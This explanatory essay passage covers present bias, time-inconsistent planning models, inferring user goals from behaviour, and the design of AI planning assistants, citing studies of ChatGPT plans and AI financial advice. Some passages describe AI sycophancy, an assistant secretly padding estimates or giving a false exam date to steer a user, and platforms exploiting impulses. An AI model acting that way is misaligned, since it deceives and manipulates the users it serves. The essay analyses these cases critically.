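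Another standard treats a person's successive selves as separate people and counts a change as an improvement only if it makes some better off and none worse off. Bernheim and Rangel point out a flaw in the usual version, in which each self cares only about the present and the future. Saving everything for the last day of life then always counts as optimal, even for someone with no present bias, because any other plan would leave the last self with less.

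Bernheim and Rangel do not rule out the long-run criterion. They allow researchers to set aside some choices for good reason, such as those a person makes while confused, and they argue that such reasons could support the criterion's judgments. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly, for example to find out which evening made the woman happier, runs into serious conceptual difficulties.

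Bratman suggests asking how she will see the matter afterwards, which could break the tie between Thursday and Friday. But hindsight has its own bias, because people tend to care less about past pleasures and pains than about future ones. Most people who woke up in hospital with no memory would rather learn that they had suffered ten hours of pain yesterday than that they would suffer nine tomorrow. On Saturday morning, the woman still has a headache, but her pleasure is over. She might regret staying late even if the harm had been only 3 units and staying had been well worth it.

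Which view is right matters less when the lapse harms someone else. Professor Procrastinate may have been right, when the time came, that skipping the review would make the summer more enjoyable, but the editor still didn't get the review.

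## How can software estimate a user's present bias and plan for it?

A planning assistant, meaning software that schedules, advises or acts for a user over time, has to predict what she will do. If it has good estimates of her present bias (β) and of her belief about that bias (β̂), it can work out where her plan will fail and change it. Getting those estimates is harder, because the software is mostly limited to data on what people do, and different wishes can lead to the same behaviour.

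### A project as a graph

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a project as a graph, in which points are stages of progress and arrows are the steps between them. Each step takes some effort. At every point, a present-biased person counts the next step at its full effort and all later steps at β times their effort. She takes the first step of whichever route seems easiest, then recalculates at the next point. If there is a reward at the end, she quits when the perceived effort of the easiest remaining route exceeds β times the reward. The model assumes that she is naive.

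In one of their examples, a student takes a three-week course and has to complete two projects by the end. A week costs her 1 unit of effort if she only attends class, 4 if she also does one project and 9 if she does both. Finishing brings a reward of 16. Her β is 0.5, so the reward always feels like 8. (Doubling present costs and leaving later ones alone would lead to the same choices.)

| Deciding in | Cheapest plan | How it feels | What she does |
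|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Nothing now, one project in each of weeks 2 and 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 | No project |
| Week 2 | Nothing now, both projects in week 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 | No project |
| Week 3 | Both projects now | 9 | Drops out, because 9 is more than 8 |

In week 2, doing one project immediately and another in week 3 would have felt like 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, only slightly worse than waiting.

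A sophisticated student knows that she will drop out if she reaches week 3 with both projects undone, so she has nothing to gain by doing no work in week 2. She does one project that week and the other in week 3. Knowing this in advance, she does nothing in week 1, because waiting feels like 5 units of effort and starting a project at once feels like 6.5. She finishes the course with a total effort of 9, the lowest possible.

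The instructor can get the same result from the naive student by requiring the first project by the end of week 2. This removes the point in the graph where she starts week 3 with nothing done. In week 2, the plan that takes her the least effort is then to do one project a week, and she finishes.

Software would not need an exact estimate of β to predict what a naive student will do. With these costs, every naive student with a β between about 0.14 and 0.56 does nothing for two weeks and drops out. One with a β between 0.56 and 0.6 does both projects in the last week, and one with a higher β does one in week 2 and one in week 3. Kleinberg and Oren prove more generally that when people have to finish a project, naive people with different values of β take at most as many different routes through a graph as it has arrows.

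### How much effort can present bias waste?

The naive woman whose job grew 80 percent costlier each week finished it at a cost of about 595, when it would have cost 3 at the start. Her graph is a row of weeks, with one arrow from each week to the next and another from each week to the finished job. Kleinberg and Oren prove that a naive person's costs can exceed the lowest possible cost by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the graph, but only if the graph contains a large structure of this kind. Software that checks a long schedule for serious waste could therefore look for repeated chances to put off the same task.

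*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) shows that a sophisticated person's total cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible cost, however large the project. With a β of 0.5, that is twice the lowest cost. Someone who underestimates her present bias even slightly loses this guarantee and can do as badly as a fully naive person. Someone who overestimates it has a weaker guarantee: if her β is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.4, her total cost is at most 2.5 times the lowest.

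When the aim is to collect rewards, a sophisticated person can instead do worse than a naive one, as in the example of the filmgoer with one coupon. A naive person always gets at least a fraction β of the best possible total, while a sophisticated one may get almost nothing.

A sophisticated person never starts a project that she will abandon. If a user keeps abandoning projects and nothing unexpected has happened, software can conclude that she is at least partly naive.

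A larger reward can make a sophisticated person less willing to start a task. Suppose the first part takes 3 units of effort, and the second part takes 3 if she does it straight away or 5 if she leaves it until later. Her β is 0.5.

- **A reward of 9** feels like 4.5. She knows she would never do the second part late, because 5 is more than 4.5. She therefore expects to do it straight away, so the whole task feels like 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, and she is just willing to start.
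- **A reward of 10** feels like 5, which is just enough to make her do the second part late. She knows she would therefore put it off, so the whole task feels like 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, and she refuses to start.
- **A reward of 11** feels like 5.5, so she starts, puts off the second part and pays 8 instead of 6.

### Which options should a planner remove?

The course deadline helped by removing an option, but removing every route except the one the planner wants the person to take can fail if the person is naive.

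Suppose that starting the violin takes a student 5 units of effort. She can then finish with intensive practice that takes 14, or with a slower course that takes 6 and then 12. Her β is 0.5, so future effort and rewards feel half as large as they are, and the reward of 26 at the end always feels like 13. At the start, the intensive plan feels like 5 + 7 = 12, so she begins. The intensive practice then feels like 14, so she switches to the slower course, which feels like 6 + 6 = 12, and finishes it. If the slower course had been her only option, it would have felt like 5 + 9 = 14 at the start, and she would never have begun. With only the intensive option, she would have begun and then quit.

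Kleinberg and Oren give an example with the same structure and note that a designer who keeps an option the person will never use may be deceiving her, though they think the self-deception can be harmless or even good for her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that unused options are never needed to motivate a sophisticated person. If she would follow a route when others are available, she would also follow it on its own. A planner therefore needs to know a user's β̂ as well as her β before it takes options away.

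A planner can also divide a task into steps, which requires only the distribution of β among its users. Suppose a task costs 12 and brings a benefit of 16, and that users' values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If users have to do the task all at once, only the quarter with a β of at least 0.75 will do it. If the planner splits it into a step costing 4 and a later one costing 8, the half with a β of at least 0.5 will do both. Kleinberg and Oren's formula for the best division gives a completion rate of about 71 percent with four steps. The earlier steps are smaller, and nobody starts and then quits. The even spread is assumed for convenience, not estimated from data.

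*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies how a planner can find the fewest changes that will get a naive person through certain essential steps. In its example, Alice wants an engineer, Bob, to evaluate software fully before he releases it. Bob's β is 0.5, so his reward of 36 feels like 18.

| Route | Cost of its three steps | How it feels at the start | Includes the full evaluation |
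|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10, 10, 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Simplified | 10, 8, 8 | 18 | No |
| Shortcut | 10, 2, 10 | 16 | No |

Bob takes the shortcut. If Alice blocks it, he takes the simplified route, which also leaves out the evaluation. So she blocks the shortcut and adds a link of weight 1 from the end of the simplified route's first step to the thorough route. Bob still starts on the simplified route. After one step, carrying on feels like 8 + 4 = 12 and crossing over feels like 1 + 10 = 11, so he crosses over and does the evaluation, although he would have refused the thorough route if Alice had told him to take it.

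Belova and colleagues prove that finding the fewest changes is NP-hard even for graphs with a simple, almost tree-like structure, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They also give algorithms that work well when the graph is simple and its routes have few different total costs. They cite work by Akagi and co-authors from 2024 and 2025 that uses a continuous-time version of the model to calculate where to place rewards. Belova and colleagues offer proofs rather than user trials, and they assume that the planner already knows the person's costs, reward and β.

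### Inferring goals from behaviour

Software can try to infer a user's present bias from her behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring a person's goals from her actions. These methods usually assume that people choose nearly the best actions for their goals, apart from random mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, objected that people's mistakes are often systematic. A method that assumes a smoker's choices are nearly the best ones for her may predict her smoking well but miss that she wants to quit.

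Their software considers many possible descriptions of a person. Each description covers what she likes, what she believes, how steeply she discounts the future, how erratic her choices are, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or time-consistent. If θ stands for one such description, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

For each description of the user, the software calculates how likely the observed actions would be if that description were true, and multiplies this by how plausible the description was beforehand. It then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

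In the main example, a vegetarian café and two donut stores are within walking distance. The short route to the café passes one of the donut stores, and a present-biased person finds donuts hard to resist when she is close to them. The table shows the route each kind of person would usually take.

| Person | Usual route |
|---|---|
| Prefers donuts | Straight to the nearest donut store |
| Prefers the café, no present bias | The short way to the café |
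| Prefers the café, naive | The short way, but she stops at the donut store she passes |
| Prefers the café, sophisticated | The long way round to the café |

Suppose these four descriptions are equally likely beforehand, and that each person takes her usual route 85 percent of the time and each of the other routes 5 percent of the time. A woman sets off towards the café and stops for donuts on the way. Given this route, the probability that she is naive is 0.85/(0.85 + 3 × 0.05), or 85 percent, and the probability that she prefers the café is 95 percent, although she ate donuts. Software limited to the two descriptions without present bias would treat her route as a random mistake and could not tell which place she prefers.

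Evans and colleagues ran their software on three walks in which one person ate donuts twice and once took the long way to the café. The software estimated a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café, while a version that didn't allow for time inconsistency estimated that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 percent thought she preferred the café, which is too close to half to show much.

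In another test, 120 people who had seen the walker go to the café on two earlier occasions rated temptation as the best explanation of her route. Another 71 people, who saw only a single walk, more often suggested that she did not know whether a place was open, or that she liked one donut store better than the other. The software ranked the same explanations highest. These tests show that the software reasons much as people do, but they cannot show whether either is right, because the figure on the map had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

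### Why more data may not settle it

Strack and Taubinsky point out that several accounts can fit the same changes of mind in an experiment. Software that estimates present bias has the same problem, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows its extent.

Sometimes behaviour is enough to tell the types apart. In one example, a naive person joins a gym but goes home instead of exercising, a sophisticated one never joins, and a resolute one joins and exercises.

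But software can know exactly which type a person is and how she discounts, watch her for an unlimited time, and still not know what would be best for her. Suppose a woman has a β of 0.5, and a gym visit is worth −10 to her now and 18 later. Going feels like −10 + 9 = −1. If the visit were instead worth −1 now and nothing later, going would also feel like −1, and she would skip it equally often. By her long-run preferences, though, a visit is worth 8 in the first case and −1 in the second. Seeing her buy a membership does not show which case is hers, because she may have enjoyed becoming a member for its own sake.

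Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every setting when people do not discount at a constant rate. They allow any combination of costs and benefits, however strange, so software that already has a rough estimate of how much effort exercise takes would face less ambiguity.

The ambiguity also isn't a problem if the software only has to predict what people will do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports that these methods have done well at predicting paths for self-driving cars. The ambiguity is a problem when the software has to act on what a person wants.

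Economists have tried to separate present bias (β) from people's goals by using events that change their future prospects but not their present costs and rewards. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) shows that this usually works in principle for sophisticated people, but the estimates are imprecise because such events do not reveal preference reversals very well. Researchers observed reversals directly in the work experiments, and an assistant could do the same by recording what a user plans and what she later chooses.

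People's behaviour also changes as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study software that tries to work out a person's goals by watching her while she is still learning how to reach them. They prove that it can do this in some settings, and that in others no such guarantee is possible. In their models, her choices improve with experience until they are close to the best. This would not describe the gym members, who were still too optimistic after years of visits.

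### How usage data can turn lapses into wants

Many online services treat use as evidence of liking and do not try to separate users' goals from their biases. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare them to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. They argue that a platform can make this mistake even if it cares only about its users' well-being.

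One model divides a user into an impulsive part and a forward-looking part, and treats the forward-looking part's preferences as what she really wants. Some items on a platform are so hard to resist that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. After other items, the forward-looking part chooses whether to stay.

Suppose each item takes time worth 1 to her and gives her a benefit worth 2 until she has had enough, which happens after four items on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its items harder to resist.

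| Chance that an item is hard to resist | Items she watches on average | Items she wanted | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 75% | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 90% | 13 | 4 | −5 |

From the first row to the third, users stay on the platform longer and longer. In the last row, the forward-looking part of the user foresees the loss, and she stops visiting altogether. This may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

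If the platform instead offered better items, so that she wanted five of them and could easily stop, her visits would also grow from four items to five. But the value of each visit would rise from 4 to 5, whereas making half the items hard to resist lowers it to 3. A test that compares only visit length cannot distinguish these changes. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms collect even a small amount of other evidence about what their content does for users. With Jens Ludwig, they later published *The Inversion Problem* (2024), which argues that algorithms should infer people's mental states as well as predict their behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which cites it, is about inferring users' motivations from their interactions with software.

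*Recommended Selves* (2026) gives the example of someone who "hate-watched" a video and doesn't want to see more like it, though her viewing record looks like a fan's. She could say so in a rating, but the paper quotes Seaver's 2019 observation that recommender systems treat behaviour as more truthful than explicit ratings. Her rating might come from the side of her that wants to watch less, but the system would give more weight to her lapse in watching the video.

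Users can try to correct a recommendation algorithm through their behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to open an item, but whose impulses determine how long she stays. Suppose a tempting item holds her for 10 minutes and a useful one for 4, and the algorithm tries to maximize the time she spends. The algorithm does better by showing her useful items only if she refuses tempting ones more than 60 percent of the time. She gives up a little enjoyment with each refusal and gets better recommendations only later.

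Shirali proves that refusing an item the algorithm recommends is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The others end up with whatever best serves the algorithm's objective. Users can influence what they are shown much more easily if they can signal dislike without refusing the item. The signal has to take a little effort and bring them no benefit, like an extra click on a button. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that earns money from every exchange and a user who wants a quick answer. The proof assumes that the algorithm already has a correct model of how each type of user behaves, and Shirali does not test the result on real users.

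### Language models and the user's patience

Some recent systems infer people's mental states much as Evans and colleagues did. *AutoToM* (2025) automatically infers a person's beliefs and goals from her actions, so researchers do not have to build a new model for each situation. *MindZero* (2026) does this continuously as a person acts, so an assistant can offer help before she asks. To plan for lapses, such a system would also have to infer β and β̂, and the same ambiguity as before would arise.

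An assistant built on a language model may also have time preferences of its own. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on choices between earlier and later rewards like those experimenters give people. Reasoning models picked the later rewards when prompted to focus on the future, but they only partly adjusted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for. The models that reasoned correctly about time also favoured the future when choosing for themselves as AI decision makers.

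An assistant that overestimates its user's patience could give bad advice that looks good. For a time-consistent student in the three-week course, doing nothing in the first week and one project in each of the other two takes 9 units of effort, no more than any other plan. An assistant that assumed its user was patient would therefore have no reason to add the deadline that keeps a naive student from dropping out.

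## Should a planning assistant rely on what users say they will do?

Suppose a student preparing for an exam tells a planning assistant that she will study for two hours every evening, though her past evenings suggest she will do less. The assistant can base her schedule on her statement or her record, or it can show her both. Her statement may be a mistaken belief, or an aspiration she never meant as a prediction. But her record may not predict how much she will study for this exam, and if the assistant ignores her plan without telling her, it overrides a decision she thinks she has made.

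### Plans that assume everything goes well

Wang and Liu watched 14 people plan a long-term goal with ChatGPT and interviewed them about it (*Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, 2025). Participants were aged 20 to over 80, and their goals included losing weight, learning to make films and managing anxiety. They liked how ChatGPT divided a large goal into steps, but often found its plans generic or idealised. One asked for a "realistic weekly schedule" of study, exercise, rest and side projects, then complained that the plans were unrealistic about free time.

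Wang and Liu conclude that ChatGPT helped more with participants' doubts about how to plan than with their doubts about whether they would follow through. They also think its encouraging tone sometimes made participants overconfident. Participants had mixed feelings about the tone. One took it as confirmation that she could succeed, while another said ChatGPT would be more believable if it complimented people less.

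Wang and Liu did not follow anyone after the interviews, so we don't know whether the plans failed. They also switched off ChatGPT's memory, so it had only what people typed during the session. An assistant in that position has to accept a user's forecast unless it asks how similar plans went before.

### Correct arithmetic on a wrong forecast

Language models also tend to side with their users. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants considered problems from 30 areas of decision-making and said which option they leaned towards before consulting a model. The model's advice disproportionately favoured that option. People planning their own time are likely to lean towards the optimistic plan.

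An adviser can also mislead a user without flattering her. Sagit Bar-Gill of Tel Aviv University gave a talk at the Business+AI Lab on whether a language-model adviser would repeat the mistake that DellaVigna and Malmendier found in people's choice of gym contracts. The lab's notice of the talk omits her results, but simple arithmetic shows how an adviser could make the mistake.

Suppose a gym charges $70 a month or $10 a visit, so the contract is cheaper for anyone who goes more than seven times a month. A woman says she will go 9.5 times a month, like the average shopper in the Californian mall. Single visits would cost her $95, so the adviser recommends the contract. If she actually goes 4.2 times, like the average member, single visits would have cost $42, and the advice costs her $28 a month. The adviser calculated correctly, but it needed to ask how often she went last month.

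Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, tested the advice that ordinary requests produce. They had 1,000 American adults write requests for help with spending and investing, and kept the 952 that passed their checks. They then simulated people who sent such requests to GPT-5.2 every year from age 22 and followed its advice. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many of the real respondents, at every age, had saved little. The results were similar with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

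The advice implied unusually high patience, or a high δ in the β-δ model. Whether that is a fault depends on how people respond. If a user saves only half of what an adviser recommends, an ambitious target may bring her close to the right amount, but a user who follows it exactly may save too much. The simulated adviser could not tell these users apart because each yearly request started without any record of earlier advice.

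Some advice depends less on a person's self-forecast because the plan can be automated, which is easier with money than with studying. One respondent, aged 25, managed money well but struggled to justify spending it. The model suggested an automatic transfer into investments each payday, and another into an account for fun. The transfers happen whether or not the person feels patient that day, so the plan does not need an accurate β̂.

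Respondents described their finances in 43 words on average, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount. When Choukhmane and colleagues gave the model a fuller, structured description and told it to act in the user's interest, its advice kept spending steadier from year to year. An assistant may therefore do better to ask for a user's record than to wait for her to volunteer it.

Forecasting what a user will do and deciding what is best for her may also require different strengths. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers about beliefs, such as estimates and probabilities, but more human-like answers about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while Claude 3 Opus gave the same irrational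 answers as most people on four of six preference questions. If newer models are similar, an assistant might predict a user's lapses well and still share her biases when it weighs tonight's rest against next week's exam. However, these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers tested the models' own answers, not their advice to users.

### Do people do what an assistant recommends?

An accurate forecast helps only if the user acts on it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide an imaginary pension among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either the riskier or the safer of two recommendations from a language model and could change their choices.

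Participants' final portfolios reflected about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations. Four in five participants changed their portfolios, nearly all of them towards the recommendation, but only about halfway. A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect. Participants who wrongly thought their own portfolio was better changed it as much as others, but less in the recommended direction. An overconfident planner might respond the same way to a warning about her schedule, though a single piece of investment advice is a rough guide to how she would respond to an assistant that knows her.

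People's trust in an assistant is a poor measure of its influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions.

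Advice can correct some mistakes while people can see it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults. In one question, a club had already booked a hotel room when a better room became available free. Without AI advice, people were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the original booking if the club had already paid $300 than if it had paid $30. The gap was 16 points among people who saw AI advice by default, but it did not shrink significantly among those who had to click to get the advice.

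The advice did not always help, and it made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look attractive. When the researchers removed the assistant and asked new questions of the same kind, including one about gym classes, people who had used it did no better than people who had not. A planning assistant may therefore have to keep correcting a user's schedule, because she may not learn to do it herself.

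People shown advice by default were also less likely to finish the survey. About 70 percent did, compared with 94 percent of those without an assistant. Part of the improvement may have come from less careful people dropping out. A planning assistant that shows a forecast before every small decision could lose users in the same way.

### Proposals that still need testing

Wang and Liu suggest that planning software should point out where plans commonly fail, simulate obstacles and offer fallback plans. It should also remember a user's preferences between sessions, adjust as she reports progress, and let her choose how encouraging it is. These suggestions respond to what participants said they wanted, and Wang and Liu did not test whether they would help anyone keep to a plan.

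Enkmann, Beermann and colleagues (2025), in *Interacting with an AI-generated Future Self to Promote Healthy Food Choices*, propose that a user talk to a chatbot that plays an older version of her, with an aged photograph and memories built from what she has told it. They planned a trial with 300 people to compare this with an ordinary chatbot and with no chatbot.

The trial would test for present bias using choices between sums of money, which are a poor measure of it, and hypothetical choices between snacks, which require no self-control. The conversations would also be deliberately vivid and positive. That might strengthen a person's motivation, but Kahneman and Tversky blamed the planning fallacy on vivid stories in which everything goes well. If the method works, it could help people start a task but still be a bad way to decide how many days they need.

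### Three ways to schedule 20 hours of study

The student has 20 hours of material to study before an exam on a fixed date. She promises two hours a day, but in the past she has averaged 1.2 hours when she promised two. She would need 10 days at two hours a day, but 17 at 1.2.

An assistant that assumes a student will follow her study plan has her start 10 days before the exam. She studies for 12 hours in that time and still has 8 hours of material left to cover.

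If an assistant plans from the student's record without telling her, it has her start 17 days before the exam, and she finishes. But 17 days at two hours a day is 34 hours, so to get her to start a week early while concealing its reason, the assistant would have to exaggerate the amount of material or give her a false exam date.

The third assistant shows her that her plan would take 10 days and that her record suggests 17, then asks when she wants to start. It can also offer reminders, spare days or a commitment device, such as a deposit she loses if she falls behind. If she, like Choi's participants, moves halfway from 10 days to 17, she starts about 13 or 14 days before the exam.

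| What happens | Days before the exam she starts | Hours a day she studies | Hours done by the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant accepts her plan | 10 | 1.2 | 12 |
| The assistant plans silently on her record | 17 | 1.2 | 20 |
| She sees both and moves halfway | 13.5 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| She sees both, accepts 17 days and then studies less | 17 | 1 | 17 |

An assistant could try to correct for this halfway response by telling her that she needs 24 days, so that she settles on 17. That would work only until she noticed that the assistant pads its estimates. She could then subtract the padding, and an honest warning about a different task would have less effect.

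### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

The last row of the table assumes that the student studies less because she can see that she has time to spare. Present bias could produce this. Suppose another hour of study tonight takes 5 units of effort, and her β is 0.7. If the schedule has no spare time, skipping the hour will lose her 8 units in the exam, which feels like 5.6 tonight, so she studies. If there are spare days, she can do the hour on one of them instead, and the 5 units of effort then feel like 3.5. So she puts it off, and may do the same the next evening.

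If seeing the 17-day plan cuts her study to one hour a day, she needs 20 days, so showing her the forecast has made it wrong. Whether a corrected forecast would be right depends on how she responds to it. A 20-day plan is accurate if she does one hour a day whenever she sees spare time, however much there is. But she may study less with every day the assistant adds. If her daily study keeps falling at the rate it fell between the 10-day and 17-day plans, for example, 20 days will also be too short.

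| Days in the plan she sees | Hours a day she then studies | Days she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 17 |
| 17 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 22 |
| 26 | 0.74 | 27 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 32 |

The student always needs more days than the plan allows. The most she ever studies within a plan is 19.3 hours, when it lasts 26 days, and that is not enough to finish. Any finish date the assistant shows her will therefore be too early, and if it kept correcting its estimate, it would keep moving the date back.

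Even so, the effect is a weak reason to accept her original plan. One hour a day for 17 days gives her 17 hours of study, compared with 12 under the 10-day plan. The longer plan would leave her worse prepared only if seeing the spare time cut her study below about 0.7 hours a day.

The drop to one hour is also an assumption, and earlier experiments suggest that the effect could go either way. Bisin and Hyndman's students did no worse with only a final deadline, and making a forecast can prompt people to act. The student might instead take the forecast as a challenge, study for 1.5 hours a day, and need 14 days.

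The assistant could remove the visible spare time from the user's plan by asking for 1.2 hours an evening for 17 days. This works if she does 1.2 hours because that is all the time she has. If she always does 60 percent of whatever she plans, she will do 0.72 hours and need 28 days. The assistant could find out which is true by changing her target for a few evenings and comparing the results, but her average from past two-hour plans fits both explanations.

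### Her intentions and her confidence

Philosophers who distinguish deciding from predicting would object to an assistant that treats how a user will spend her evenings as a fact to look up. She may have made a real decision to change, and she has no chance to say so if the assistant plans without consulting her.

A student who intends to study for two hours a day also intends to finish the material. If an assistant plans around the two hours because she said so, she may not finish. The assistant can first ask how much she wants to study and then how much it should plan for, since people tend to answer the second question more realistically after stating an ideal.

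A blunt forecast of failure might also stop her from starting if she needs to feel fairly confident first, as in Bénabou and Tirole's theory. She might also respond to her record by planning less, as Breig and colleagues' participants seem to have done, perhaps lowering her target from two hours to one.

The assistant can reduce this risk through the timing and content of what it says. When the student chooses a starting date, she needs to know about the 17 days, but she doesn't need a reminder every evening when she sits down to work. The assistant can also tell her frankly how many hours she is likely to do and how much each hour helps.

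### Errors about individuals

The methods for estimating present bias described earlier can be accurate on average but wrong for every individual user. Suppose all of an assistant's users promise to work two hours a day on a 20-hour project, but only a third do so and the rest work one hour. An assistant that plans around the average of 1.33 hours would allow everyone 15 days. The reliable users would finish in 10 days, and the others would need 20.

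The user's own record is a better guide, but a new user has none, and an old record may be out of date. The assistant can combine the two sources and let the evidence shift the forecast. Suppose it starts with an average of 1.2 hours for people who promise two, and treats that average as worth ten evenings of evidence about her. If she then studies for two hours on each of the first five evenings, the combined estimate is

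(10 × 1.2 + 5 × 2) / 15 ≈ 1.47 hours

She has 10 hours of material left, so the assistant now expects her to need 7 more days, for a total of 12 instead of 17. The weight of ten evenings is a judgement. A larger weight keeps the assistant from overreacting to a lucky first week, but makes it slower to recognize that a user has really changed.

A student may have a reason to expect to study more this time, such as a week off work, that doesn't appear in the record of her past study hours. If the assistant shows her its forecast, it can ask what is different. People can usually think of a reason, so the assistant should treat a stated reason as weaker evidence than a few evenings of actual study. The record also won't show whether she has misjudged how long the material takes.

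### Who else benefits from knowing her weaknesses?

The assistant has to record what a user does as well as what she says to learn that she does 1.2 hours when she promises two. Over time, it could learn when she skips the gym, overspends or gives up on a plan. One of Wang and Liu's participants found it easier to raise personal problems with ChatGPT than with a friend who might repeat them. Wang and Liu warn that privacy will matter more as assistants remember more between sessions.

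An estimate of a user's present bias is sensitive because other people could use it against her. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), the contract law scholar Oren Bar-Gill worries that algorithms will exploit and worsen people's biases. An algorithm that identifies someone as present-biased might, for example, flood her with advertisements for floating-rate mortgages, which are often cheap at first and expensive later. The article does not report that anyone has done this, but the estimate an assistant uses to start a user's revision early would also help a lender design her loan.

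For the exam, a scheduling assistant needs only one ratio for one kind of task, such as 60 percent for evening study, rather than a full profile. It could store that ratio on her device, where she could inspect, correct or reset it, and delete the daily log.

The developer's interest may also differ from hers, depending on how the developer earns money. A developer who earns money from each conversation gains when she returns to replan, and an assistant that always accepts her optimistic schedule may bring her back more often than one that helps her plan realistically. A developer who charges a flat monthly fee gains from users who expect to use the assistant constantly but rarely open it, just as a gym gains from members who rarely come. The developer's income doesn't depend on whether she finishes her revision in either case.

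Choukhmane and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, because the general-purpose models they tested mostly gave conventional financial guidance and did not simply endorse what people were already doing. But users would struggle to notice if this changed. Maier and colleagues' participants rated the chatbots as both more sycophantic and more trustworthy, so high trust ratings do not show that an adviser is candid. A developer could check whether its assistant helps by comparing users' planned and actual finishing dates.

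### Matching the design to the decision

How much weight the assistant should give to her record depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose the student has a 25% chance of keeping her promise and needing 10 days, a 50% chance of needing 17, and a 25% chance of needing 25. The table shows the average penalty for allowing each number of days. A spare day is one she set aside but did not need.

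| Cost of a mistake | Allow 10 days | Allow 17 days | Allow 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spare day costs 5, a late day costs 1 | 7.25 | 10.75 | 38.75 |
| Both cost 1 | 7.25 | 3.75 | 7.75 |
| A spare day costs 1, a late day costs 5 | 36.25 | 11.75 | 7.75 |

The same forecast of a user's behavior can call for different plans. If being late hardly matters and her time before the task is valuable, the assistant can accept her promise even though she will probably break it. For an exam she cannot retake, it should suggest more time than she is likely to need. Only she can say which situation she is in, which is a reason to show her the forecast when the stakes are high.

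If a user can easily change the plan, the assistant can start with the user's own forecast and collect evidence. A woman choosing a gym contract, for example, could pay by the visit for a month to learn how often she goes. If she goes 9.5 times, she pays $25 more than she would have under the contract. If she goes 4.2 times, she saves $28. This approach works badly for an exam with a fixed date. If the student starts 10 days ahead and the assistant waits five days to see how she does, she has 14 hours of material left and only five days to study it.

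Silent adjustments make most sense for small, frequent decisions, when the user has agreed to the adjustments in advance. A user who always leaves home ten minutes late might set her calendar to show every departure time ten minutes early without reminding her of the change. A fully naive user will not ask for this commitment device, but the assistant could offer it to her once, along with her record of leaving late.

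A planning assistant should be more careful about offering penalties than reminders, since Carrera and colleagues' gym contracts seem to have left people worse off on average. Before the student stakes a deposit on two hours a day, the assistant should tell her how often she would probably lose it, based on her record. A reminder does little harm if the forecast is wrong, so the assistant can offer one on much weaker evidence.

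Other people may also rely on the student's schedule. Suppose she has promised to send a friend her notes when she finishes studying. If the date is wrong, the friend is inconvenienced, like the editor waiting for Professor Procrastinate's review. The assistant can leave the student's target at two hours an evening and still suggest that she promise the notes in 17 days.
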